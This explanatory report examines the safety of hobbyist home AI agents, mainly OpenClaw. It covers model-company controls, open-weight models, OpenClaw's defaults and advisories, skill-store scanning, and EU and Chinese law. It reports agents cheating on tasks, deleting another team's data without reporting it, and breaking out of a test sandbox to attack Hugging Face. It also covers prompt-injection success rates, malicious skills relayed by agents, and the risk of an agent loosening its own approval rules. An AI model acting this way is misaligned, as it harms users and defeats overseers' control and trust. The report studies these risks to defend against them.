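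Factory robots were in use for years before the first deaths. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026), a history on the makers' site Hackaday, opens with the death of Robert Williams, a worker killed by a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan on 25 January 1979. In 1978, the lack of reported deaths could have made factory robots seem safe. Most hobby robots are much smaller and weaker than Ford's, which is a better reason to expect few serious injuries than the lack of reported injuries so far.

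Even when something goes wrong, the cause can be hard to establish. If a heat mat starts a fire, the fire may also destroy the Raspberry Pi and its log, and investigators would have little reason to suspect a language model rather than a cheap relay. Near misses leave even less evidence. The incidents with the bin and the glass door are on record only because researchers at Anthropic were watching, stopped the robot, and chose to publish what happened.

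## How much can the companies that make the models do?

In January 2025 OpenAI cut off an engineer who had connected its technology to a motorised rifle mount. This is the clearest case of a model company stopping a hobby project. The engineer, who posts videos as STS 3D, had no apparent connection with the military or an arms company.

The machine began as a motorised swivel chair, which he started showing in August 2024, according to Kowatek's *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*. By November he had turned the same base into a gun mount that could rotate to any angle and fire using a small motor. His videos show only blanks and simulated lasers. The moving base is older than the OpenAI service he later connected to it. OpenAI released that service, which lets other programs hold a spoken conversation with a model, on 1 October 2024 (*Introducing the Realtime API*,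 2024).

In the video that made the project famous, he announced, "ChatGPT, we're under attack from the front left and front right," and told it to respond accordingly. The rifle swung round and fired at the nearby walls. He seems to have treated the project partly as a joke. Tangermann's *Engineer Creates OpenAI-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle, Rides It Like Mechanical Bull* quotes the line "This is Skynet build version 0.0.420.69", a reference to the computer network that tries to exterminate humanity in the Terminator films.

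Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* reports that OpenAI told the news site Futurism it had "proactively identified this violation of our policies" and told the engineer to stop before the site contacted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* adds that OpenAI revoked his access to the service.

The quoted statement doesn't explain how OpenAI found him. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that the company had viewed the video. That would have been enough, because his TikTok caption, reproduced by BroBible, read "OpenAI Realtime API project integration". So the case is weak evidence that a company can spot a dangerous device from the requests the device sends.

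The cut-off also removed a fairly small part of the machine. OpenAI's model interpreted his speech and returned directions, while his own motors and code did the aiming. He still had the motors, the code and the rifle. Gizmodo points out that open-source models could do the same job, and for commands as simple as "front left" he could have used a speech-recognition program and a short list of phrases, with no language model. It is unclear whether he tried either. The cut-off did show other builders that OpenAI would act against a weapon, at least one that millions of people might see.

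### Four ways to intervene

A model company can train its model to refuse some requests, ban certain uses in its policies, monitor accounts for those uses, and set the price and terms for connecting other people's software. In the rifle case, the model's training evidently didn't prevent the demonstration. OpenAI had a policy against it, but somebody had to notice the violation, and only withdrawing access had a direct effect.

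The policy had two relevant parts. As OpenAI's spokesperson summarised it, customers couldn't build or operate weapons with the company's services, or "automate certain systems that can affect personal safety". The ban on weapons plainly covered the rifle. The other part is much harder for a hobbyist to apply. A heater, a door lock and a tall robot on wheels can all affect somebody's safety, and a reader can't tell from the word "certain" which of them OpenAI had in mind. Someone with a heat mat under a tomato plant would hardly expect to be breaking the rules. (This was the wording in January 2025, and companies revise these policies often.)

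Some of the coverage accused OpenAI of inconsistency, since a month earlier it had announced a partnership with Anduril, which makes military drones and missiles. The accusation has some merit. OpenAI could answer that it knows who Anduril is and that their joint system is for defending against drones. That wouldn't settle whether the partnership was a good idea. But OpenAI doesn't know who a stranger with an account is or what their system is for, which is the main difficulty with supervising people at home.

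### What the requests reveal

Suppose a home agent has a tool called "turn", and the model replies to a prompt with a request to turn 40 degrees left. The company that runs the model receives the prompt, the tool's description and any results that come back, but it has no direct access to the device. The same request could move a security camera, a garden sprinkler or a rifle. Because the builder writes the description, a dishonest builder can call the rifle a camera mount.

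Gizmodo suggested guardrails like those in photocopiers that refuse to copy banknotes. Genuine banknotes share features that a machine can recognise, but a command to turn left has no similar marker. "We're under attack" is a better clue, but people also say it when playing games.

Pictures would reveal more, and many home agents send them. But a company that examined them closely would be looking at people's kitchens and front doors, which many hobbyists object to. Some would switch to a model that runs at home, where the company could see nothing. Closer monitoring can therefore reduce what a company is able to see, though nobody seems to have measured how many people would switch.

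A company that supplies only the model to an OpenClaw user can train it to ask before opening a lock. But the company can't enforce a confirmation step like the one Google enforced for Gemini, because the code that operates the lock is on the user's computer.

Cutting off access is much less precise and can affect people who have done nothing wrong. Louie's *Claude Fable 5 Arrived, Then the US Government Took It Offline* describes an order that the US Commerce Department issued in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, the order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and a related model. Anthropic decided that the only workable way to comply was to switch both models off for everyone.

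That was a government order unrelated to hobbyists, but it shows how suddenly a hosted model can become unavailable. An agent that depended on Fable 5 to turn off a pump would have stopped getting replies. Depending on its settings, it might instead have switched to a backup model without notifying its owner, as one Reddit user's agent did. A company that cuts off someone's account over a dangerous project could create the same problem if a heater is already running. That is a good reason for the heater to have its own thermostat, and perhaps for the company to give notice when the danger isn't urgent.

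### Subscriptions and OpenClaw

The access rules that affected the most hobbyists in 2026 were about payment. Many people had been running OpenClaw on a flat-rate Claude subscription, although the Hugging Face researcher with the Jetson had understood in February that Anthropic didn't permit this. On 4 April Anthropic began charging subscribers separately for using Claude with OpenClaw, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026).

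Anthropic said it had priced the plans for people typing into a chat window. A person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts in a day, while an agent can generate thousands of requests. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's own agent, Claude Code, said the company was prioritizing customers of its own products and its pay-per-use service. Steinberger, by then at OpenAI, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed software and then moving to "lock out open source". Both explanations could be true, since running agents is expensive but Claude Code was still included in the subscriptions.

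The cost of the change to a typical hobbyist is hard to establish. The Next Web puts a full day of autonomous running at $1,000 to $5,000 and mentions users whose bills rose by 10 to 50 times. Forrester's *OpenClaw Is Dead* gives a much lower estimate of $25 to $50 a day for its writer, a self-described demanding user. That would be $750 to $1,500 a month, or about four to eight times the price of the $200 subscription. The Hugging Face researcher's $400 in a week is close to that range. The Next Web's daily figures may describe a few extreme cases, since even the lower one is 20 times the top of Forrester's range.

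The rules then changed several more times:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| 4 April | Required separate payment for using Claude subscriptions with OpenClaw, with a one-time credit worth a month's subscription |
| 13 May | Announced a monthly credit for outside agents, kept apart from ordinary use and due to begin on 15 June |
| 15 June | Paused that plan and stated that use through third-party apps still counted towards subscription limits |
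| 7 October | Added monthly credits for its paid-by-use service to the Max, Ultra and Team plans |

Zed (2026), which makes a code editor that can run Claude, had to explain the May plan to its users because it confused so many of them. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) reports angry replies from subscribers, some of whom said they were moving to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer new business customers two free months.

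The later notices, in Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026), don't mention OpenClaw by name, so it's unclear whether the June notice restored the arrangement that ended in April. The October credits cover the use of Claude by programs that connect with a key from the subscriber's linked developer account, which presumably includes OpenClaw if its owner supplies such a key.

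Prices affect safety, although Anthropic didn't present any of this as a safety measure. An owner who pays for every heartbeat has a reason to run fewer, and an agent that wakes twice a day has fewer chances to do damage than one that wakes 48 times. The owner also has a reason to switch to a cheaper model. If that model is easier to fool or more likely to take shortcuts, the higher price has made the household less safe. No one seems to have followed OpenClaw users through the April change to see which effect was larger.

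### How much the choice of model matters

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests launched on 1 December 2026, provides some evidence on shortcuts. One test measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. Cheating here includes tampering with whatever scores the work, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected.

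In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. A home agent asked to tidy a family computer might do something similar.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

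| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The small differences don't mean much. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Astra's or to Gemini 4 Neon's. The difference between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be explained by the margin of error.

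A company's name alone is a poor guide to how its models behave, since Google made both Gemini 4 Neon and the model with the worst score. An owner who switches to another model from the same company could get a very different agent. Because most owners choose from the models on offer and don't retrain them, these differences give the companies a good deal of influence over what happens in people's homes.

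The ranking changes when the danger comes from outside. Gray Swan also tested prompt injection by measuring the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks would succeed against a model. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, at 2.3%, while the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro reached 64.7% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%, according to Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026). If the attacks were independent and equally hard to resist, each would succeed against Kimi about 7% of the time. Even that rate is a risk, because a stranger can send 15 emails in a minute.

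Gray Swan's nine risk areas include security, data protection and loss of control, but none is about physical devices such as pumps, heaters or robot arms. The cheating score doesn't measure whether a model understands what it sees. The Claude model that walked a robot into a bin wasn't cheating. The score also doesn't measure whether an agent will obey "stop" when its context window is full, which was Summer Yue's problem.

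Any count of cheating also depends on how well the testers detect it. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses a language model to look for cheating in its evaluations and treats the results as minimum estimates, because that model may miss some. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it sells private evaluations to the companies it ranks. These are still the best public figures for comparing how current models behave as agents, since most of the alternatives come from the companies' own tests.

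A low score for one model doesn't guarantee the same for its maker's other agents either. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems while looking for ways to raise their test score. This happened in a company's own testing programme, with specialists nearby.

### Models that need no account

A hobbyist who loses access to a hosted model can download an open-weight one, and the best of these aren't far behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight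 model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The figure depends partly on the day he chose. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's files came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day because no better open-weight model appeared. Companies may also have had stronger models that they hadn't released. Epoch AI, a research group that uses a different index, puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

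The measured gap also depends on the kind of test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because public questions get into training data. If that is still the case, the gap for open-weight models may be somewhat larger than Raschka's number.

For most home projects, though, it matters little whether the gap between open and closed models is three months or ten. STS 3D needed a model that could turn "front left" into a direction, and OpenAI sold one in 2024. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) concludes that open and closed models can both do software tasks that take a person under eight hours. Deciding whether to water a plant takes a person a few seconds. A three-month lead may matter a great deal for the most dangerous uses of AI, such as attacks on well-defended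 computers, but it gives a company very little control over what a hobbyist does with a motor and a Raspberry Pi.

Size is a bigger obstacle. Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up a model), according to the investor Tunguz. Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory, 175 times the capacity of the 8 GB graphics cards on which Home Assistant's contributor got good results. So people aren't running the models at the top of these rankings on a Mac mini. A hobbyist who wants Kimi K3 will usually have to rent it from a hosting company, which can also set rules and close accounts. But several hosts can offer the same model, so a ban from one needn't end the project.

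### What stays in the file

Once people download an open-weight model, its developer can no longer monitor how they use it, set a price for using it or cut off their access. The developer keeps some influence through training, because the refusals and other behavior it trained into the model are part of the downloaded weights. Hobbyists who run the model at home get that behavior even if they never read the developer's usage policy.

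Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, said of organisations that host an open-weight model for their own staff or for others, "You want to know there is reasonable alignment in there by default." This applies at least as well to hobbyists, who have no security department to add protections afterwards. Developers seem to have room to improve, since the worst of the four open-weight models tested cheated more than twice as often as the best. Gray Swan and Nvidia are also introducing 12 more tests, partly to cover risks from open-weight models, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

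Owners can undo a company's training by altering the model file. Members of r/LocalLLaMA were already using models with the filters removed, and they didn't have to remove the filters themselves, because once one person has altered a model, anybody can download the result. Andy Ayrey retrained an open-weight model to create Truth Terminal. Training therefore offers hardly any protection against a person who has decided to remove it. It does much more for people who never thought about removing it, who are probably the majority, though nobody has counted them.

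People can also damage a model's training without meaning to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating a few per cent of the training data was enough to make models dishonest on unrelated subjects. This was a research experiment on dishonesty, so it doesn't show that refusals would disappear as easily. But a hobbyist who retrains a model on old chat logs to give a household robot more personality could well include a few per cent of bad examples, and would have no particular reason to test the robot's honesty afterwards.

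The developer can't remotely repair a model that someone has downloaded. It can publish a better version, but nobody has to install it, and some members of r/LocalLLaMA chose downloaded models because no company could change them.

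## How much can open-source projects and skill stores do?

OpenClaw runs on settings its maintainers chose unless the user changes them. Good defaults can protect more homes than good advice because they also reach people who never read forums or security guides. Even among the control panels that owners had put on the open internet, most still required an access token, probably because nobody had bothered to remove it.

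Default settings have mattered more since OpenClaw simplified its installer in version 2.0, because many people may now have a working agent before they see any security settings.

### What a new installation limits

The May 2026 version of OpenClaw's security documentation states plainly which protections are on. It describes warnings in the prompt as "soft guidance only", lists the limits that code enforces, and says owners can turn those limits off. The table combines this version with the project's later pages.

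| Safeguard | On by default? | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the same computer can reach the control panel | Yes, except in container images | Enforced |
| The panel requires a token or password | Yes | Enforced |
| The owner must approve strangers who message the agent | Yes, in most chat apps | Enforced |
| Labels tell the model that outside text is untrusted | Yes | Advisory |
| The owner approves commands before they run | No | Enforced when on |
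| Commands run in a sandbox | No | Enforced when on |
| A scan blocks plugins with critical problems | Yes | Enforced, with an override |
| OpenClaw refuses releases that ClawHub has quarantined as malicious | Yes | Enforced, for ClawHub only |

The exception for containers, which OpenClaw mentions in an October overview, could expose careful owners to a risk they don't expect. Running the agent in a container is common safety advice, but doing so may also make the control panel reachable from other machines. The owner then relies on the token to keep strangers out, and tokens can leak. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that in versions before 2026.1.29, clicking a malicious link could make OpenClaw send its token to an attacker.

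The default for commands is much looser. The agent can run any command on its owner's computer without asking, which OpenClaw calls a deliberate choice for an assistant with one trusted user. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, from a May release, states that "YOLO is the default host behavior unless you tighten it explicitly". This default may have loosened during the spring, since an OpenClaw security advisory about a February version mentions that a Mac running commands for the agent refused them by default. But the advisory is about a different problem and contains only one remark on this, so the change may have been narrower than it looks.

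Owners who want the agent to ask before running commands can turn on approvals. OpenClaw's June documentation lists five modes, from blocking every command to allowing every command. In the "auto" mode, commands on the owner's list run directly, an automatic reviewer checks the rest, and a person decides only if the reviewer doesn't. OpenClaw enforces approvals on the machine that runs the command, so they apply regardless of what the model outputs, although some full-access modes skip them.

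OpenClaw also stops the agent from using its built-in settings tool to rewrite the approval rules, which partly addresses the worry that an agent could remove its own limits. An agent that can run any command could presumably still edit the settings file directly, so the protection works best when the owner also restricts which commands it can run.

Sandboxing is optional too, and TechSpot reported that it was still off by default in version 2.0. Recent versions automatically run commands in a sandbox if one is available, as Zheng and colleagues write, but only after the owner has turned sandboxing on. Otherwise, according to OpenClaw's documentation, the automatic setting runs them on the computer itself.

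The documentation also includes stricter settings that owners can copy, which block commands and file access. An agent with these settings couldn't have installed the transcription program that Béchard's agent found, and many people would miss abilities like that.

These defaults weaken one of the maintainers' complaints about their critics. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, OpenClaw's founder, Steinberger, objects to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He writes that the agents had administrator powers, disabled guardrails, broad command access and no sandbox, and that the researchers presented this setup as what users get "out of the box". The administrator powers do seem to have been unusual, but by May OpenClaw's defaults did include broad command access and no sandbox.

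### What 470 advisories have in common

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories, or notices that describe flaws in a program, by the part of OpenClaw each one concerns. The advisories were filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories |
|---|---|
| The gateway, which connects all the other parts | 121 |
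| Connections to chat apps | 119 |
| Rules about which commands may run | 77 |
| Tools that carry out the model's requests | 69 |
| The sandbox | 39 |
| Plugins and skills | 28 |
| Text that reaches the model | 11 |
| Everything else | 6 |

OpenClaw usually closes prompt injection reports without action unless the attack also gets past a limit such as sign-in or the sandbox. The low number for text that reaches the model therefore doesn't mean that prompt injection is rare.

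Suwansathit and colleagues' main finding is that each part of OpenClaw had its own rules for whom and what to trust, with no overall policy. This caused problems in the chat apps. An owner can list the people who may give the agent orders, and OpenClaw had separate code for checking that list on each of 15 messaging platforms. Some of this code accepted a sender's display name, which anyone can change. If the owner had allowed "alice", a stranger could rename themselves "alice" and take control. Thirteen advisories describe this mistake in different apps. The developers had considered username matching a feature on Telegram, so the project had an automated test to confirm that it worked.

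The researchers argue that one shared identity check would have prevented all thirteen flaws. OpenClaw fixed them by relying on permanent account numbers instead of names. Owners can still turn name matching back on for Slack, Discord and a few other apps, using a setting whose name begins with "dangerously".

Flaws that look minor on their own can also combine. In one case, a tool could send the gateway's token to an address the model supplied, and anyone with that token could change the list of commands that needed no approval. Fixing one part would have broken this chain but left the trust between the components unchanged.

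The sandbox had a similar weakness. OpenClaw relied on the default protections of Docker, the software that ran its containers, and passed requests to weaken those protections on to Docker without checking them first. The fix added 691 lines of code and removed six, which suggests the original sandbox had hardly any checks of its own.

Advisories count flaws, so they don't measure how many people suffered a break-in. Most of the flaws the paper examines closely were also disclosed in February, and the project has changed a lot since then. But the underlying problem seems to have lasted. The security company Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, none of them critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The recurring ones included permissions that got lost between the steps of a request, and checks on one thing followed by actions on another.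 The maintainers have repaired these flaws as well.

*Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading* describes 148 search rules, based on earlier flaws and reports, that check proposed code for the same mistakes. The rules should stop a developer from repeating an old error in a new chat connection, but they cover only known mistakes. A shared policy would cover cases that nobody has reported yet.

### Checking what people upload

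ClawHub now combines several automatic scanners with checks on where the code came from and review by human moderators. It can label a particular release as suspicious or malicious and block the download. ClawHub can enforce this only on its own downloads, so people can still install a file that somebody sent them.

The scanners often disagree about which skills are malicious. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub that compared three scanners. Of the skills flagged as malicious by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and just 0.69% by all three. The scanners disagree partly because they look for different things. VirusTotal mainly detects malware in the files, while SkillSpector checks what the instructions might lead an agent to do.

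If ClawHub blocked only the skills that all three scanners flagged, it would let nearly all the suspicious ones through, but if it blocked every skill that any scanner flagged, it would hold up many harmless ones. The maintainers have already had to deal with false alarms. In one month they closed more than 700 moderation issues, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose skills the scanners had wrongly marked as suspicious.

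Some malicious skills contain no harmful code for a scanner to find. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a fake Yahoo Finance skill whose instructions claimed that users needed to download an extra program from elsewhere. The agent would pass this on in its own words, and an owner who trusted the agent might install the program by hand. The agent's approval settings and sandbox would not apply, because the owner would be running the command.

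### A safety guide in the form of a skill

For people who would never read a page of security settings, Zheng and colleagues wrote seven pieces of plain advice, such as using prepaid credit and backing up files before a big job. They packaged the advice as a skill called Aegis4All. The user types "safe check" to scan the installation, "inject rules" to add safety rules to the agent's files, and "show guide" for instructions on fixing what the scan found.

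Some of the skill's fixes change OpenClaw's settings, which code enforces. The "inject rules" command adds 146 lines of text to files that the model reads at the start of each session. These rules are weaker because they are only advisory.

In a test on two computers, the scan's score rose from 58 to 76 out of 100 on Linux and from 62.5 to 76.5 on Windows. Some of the improvement may not reflect better security. The Linux machine lost points for having no setting for messages from strangers, but OpenClaw requires the owner's approval by default when that setting is missing, so adding it would earn points for a protection that was probably already on. The reported Linux fixes also didn't include turning on the sandbox, which the first scan had found off.

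The skill did not move the agent to a less powerful user account, because that would have shut the agent down partway through. This was sensible, but it left the owner to set up one of the most useful protections by hand.

The researchers then gave the skill to ten volunteers with no programming or system administration experience. All ten completed the scan and fixed at least one problem, and their average score rose from 67.75 to 83.30. Six made all the recommended fixes and four made some. Understanding the instructions seemed to matter most, since six of the seven people who understood them made all the fixes and none of the three who found them confusing did.

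The volunteers also rated their security knowledge and attitudes slightly higher afterwards, at 3.61 out of 5, up from 3.29. Confidence in changing settings was still the lowest-rated item, at 2.90.

This is encouraging evidence that people without technical training can improve an agent's settings with guidance. It doesn't show that their agents became harder to attack, because the researchers measured success with the skill's own score and didn't attack the agents before and after. The study also had no comparison group, such as people using a printed checklist. Attackers have disguised malicious skills as security scanners, so a beginner looking for a tool like Aegis4All could easily install a malicious one instead.

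### Other frameworks and outside help

People who distrust OpenClaw's defaults can choose a framework that isolates the agent from the start. *NanoClaw V2* (Cohen, 2026) describes one that combines isolation with approval requests shown as cards in messaging apps, and claims this can "effectively solve" the trade-off between an agent's abilities and its safety. Cohen is promoting his own product, however, and isolation does not protect the accounts an owner connects to the agent.

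A program built on OpenClaw's ideas may be no safer than the original. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 113 of 205 test attacks (about 55%) succeeded against QClaw. Attempts to collect passwords and keys succeeded 85.7% of the time. The researchers chose the attacks, so these figures aren't the odds of a break-in at home, but they do show that someone who switches to a variant still needs to check its settings. Because OpenClaw's code is free to copy, anyone can publish a version with the safeguards removed, and the foundation could do little about it.

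Large companies have supplied some of the labour that volunteers can't. According to Steinberger, Nvidia contributed engineers and worked on two related projects, NemoClaw and OpenShell, while Tencent pays full-time maintainers to work on security, stability and ClawHub. These contributions help hobbyists even if the companies mainly want a safer product for business customers. But the added safeguards can have flaws too. clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) describes a fault in the OpenShell sandbox that let an attacker write files outside it. The maintainers have since fixed the fault.

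Skill stores for robots, such as the AgenticROS marketplace, need a check beyond malware scanning, because a skill with no malware could still drive a heavy robot too fast for a living room. The store could require each skill to declare a maximum speed, and the framework could enforce it, much as ROSClaw enforces a speed cap. It is unclear whether AgenticROS does anything like this.

### Tired owners and busy volunteers

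OpenClaw's maintainers write that approval requests arrive "faster than anyone can read them", so users soon switch to YOLO mode to get on with their work. YOLO mode is also the default, so users who never changed the setting were already in it. One remedy is to make requests easier to judge, and the approval window now highlights a destructive command hidden inside a longer one.

Owners can also approve commands from a phone, which is convenient when they are out of the house. In iMessage, for instance, a "like" on the request allows the command once. OpenClaw ignores reactions from its own account so that the agent can't approve its own requests. But because approval takes only one tap, owners can easily approve a request without reading it.

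Security reports are tiring for the maintainers too, most of whom have day jobs. People filed 1,309 advisories between 10 January and 30 April. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid, including 95 of the 109 filed as critical. Steinberger recalls that five reports a year used to be annoying, while fifteen a day "breaks the process". The maintainers judge reports by their own rules, so some they closed as invalid may describe behaviour that an outsider would call unsafe. Even so, hundreds of poor reports took time that could have gone into repairs.

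### Faster repairs and old versions

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw quickly became safer because it was open, so anyone could inspect the code and offer a fix. *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures* offers some support. In it, Fort reports that his security company used an AI system to find and help fix 15 flaws within a couple of weeks in February, about a fifth of the 73 advisories that Suwansathit and colleagues counted in the first wave.

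The rate of new advisories also fell, from 12.5 a day in late February to between five and six a day from March to mid-April. This fits Steinberger's claim that reports declined as the software improved, although some researchers may have moved on to other targets. AISLE has a business interest in advertising its discoveries, but outsiders without access to the code would have found it much harder to write the fixes.

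A fix protects only the people who install it, and publishing one can show attackers what is wrong with older versions. Automatic updates are off by default, according to OpenClaw's *Automatic updates*. Before version 2.0, the project released more than three updates a week, and TechSpot reports complaints through July that the gateway wouldn't start after some of them. Version 2.0 also changed how OpenClaw stores conversations, which makes it hard to go back to an earlier version if something breaks. Owners whose agents work have understandable reasons not to update them.

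The project has responded with a long-term support version, which received the fixes from the Trail of Bits audit. OpenClaw's blog also describes work on updates that don't break a working agent. Zheng and colleagues advise installing security fixes immediately but waiting three to five days before installing other updates. This is reasonable, but it requires a non-technical owner to read the release notes and tell the two apart.

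It is unclear how many home users keep their agents up to date. SecurityScorecard's count of vulnerable installations is the closest available measure, but it covers only those visible from the internet in early 2026. Such a scan can't detect agents that accept connections only from their own computer. This is OpenClaw's safest default, and the versions run by owners who kept it can't be counted from outside.

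## Can the law and the habits of older hobbies reach home builders?

People in the European Union, China and the United States don't seem to need a licence, a test or a registration to run an agent at home for their own use. Lawmakers wrote the newer rules mostly for companies that sell or supply software. When a home agent harms somebody, the owner's duties come mainly from much older law on carelessness and defamation.

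### Personal use in European law

The EU's AI Act puts duties on a "deployer", someone who uses an AI system under their own authority. The European Commission's *Recital 13* confirms that the term excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. Article 2(10), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reprints, exempts only activity that is "purely" personal. Someone who uses a model to water a houseplant is clearly exempt. A project like DeVido's, which began at home and became a company's prototype, would be harder to classify.

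The exemption also has a gap, because Article 2(10) mentions only deployers. The Act places separate duties on a "provider", who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under their own name, even for free. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so on a literal reading, a person who builds an agent for their own house could be a provider.

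This probably matters little in practice, because most of a provider's duties concern high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The Act also exempts systems released under open-source licences unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules. The transparency rules are the most likely to affect a hobbyist. They require providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious, and an agent that emails strangers under a human name might break them. No court seems to have ruled on a case like this. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026 and that an amendment in July moved the high-risk deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028.

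The Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, covers the security of hardware and software sold in Europe. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and flaws that attackers are exploiting, and most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These include shipping products with secure default settings and, where appropriate, with automatic security updates switched on. OpenClaw currently ships with automatic updates off.

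OpenClaw's foundation may not have to change that, because the Act has a category with lighter duties for organisations that support open-source software without selling it. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that provides sustained support for particular open-source products "intended for commercial activities". The foundation plausibly fits, since Nvidia and Microsoft build business products on OpenClaw. A steward must have a documented security policy, help developers handle flaws properly, and cooperate with the authorities. OpenSSF's *Stewards Playbook* explains that a steward doesn't have the full duties of a manufacturer, and the Act exempts it from fines. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) acknowledges that the role's boundaries are still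 uncertain because it is so new.

A company that sold small computers with OpenClaw already installed would be a manufacturer, so from December 2027 it would have to ship the same free software with safer settings than the foundation must.

### Who counts as a manufacturer

The third European law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software, even if they weren't careless. It covers only products first supplied after 8 December 2026, so it won't help anyone harmed by a pump or program already on the market before then. Each member state also has to write the rules into its own law.

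The directive counts someone who makes a product "for their own use" as a manufacturer. But Article 11 exempts manufacturers from liability if they can prove that they neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, and the directive defines both as commercial acts. A hobbyist whose robot never leaves the garage is therefore not liable under the directive, but would lose this protection by starting a business that sells the robot.

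The directive does not cover free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. People disagree about how far this exclusion extends, according to Heise's *Software providers beware*. OpenClaw illustrates why, since volunteers maintain it and nobody pays to use it, but large companies fund some of the work and profit from the result.

A skill is often a page of ordinary English that tells a model what to do, which makes it harder to classify under the directive. The directive's introductory text, available from Lexaris, says that neither information nor "the mere source code of software" is a product. If someone sold a plant-watering skill that specified the wrong amount of water, a court would have to decide whether the skill was software or information.

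### China's advice and its courts

China responded to OpenClaw faster than Europe, mostly with advice. On 22 March 2026, the national computer emergency centre and a cybersecurity association published guidelines telling individual users to install OpenClaw only on a separate device or in an isolated environment, to avoid running it with administrator rights, and to keep sensitive personal data out of it (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*). OpenClaw users were already giving one another much the same advice.

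According to a related alert, OpenClaw's default settings let anyone connect remotely without authentication. This seems to conflict with Censys's finding that most exposed panels still required an access token. The alert may have been about older versions or particular cloud installations.

At the end of March, China's cybersecurity standards body published a draft guide to installing, configuring, using and removing agents of this kind, according to MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* (2026). CFR's *China's Platform Economy Is an AI Deployment Engine* mentions bans on such agents in several schools and in state-owned enterprises, but none on using them at home.

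National policy followed on 8 May, when three government bodies issued a document on agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates it in full. The document separates decisions only the user may make, those the agent may make with permission, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the final say over all of them. The document subjects sensitive industries to testing, filing and recalls, and leaves "daily entertainment and office work" to self-assessment, platforms and industry rules. Wang Xinrui, a lawyer quoted in *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, reads it as aimed at governments, state firms and major platforms. It would affect hobbyists mostly through the services they use.

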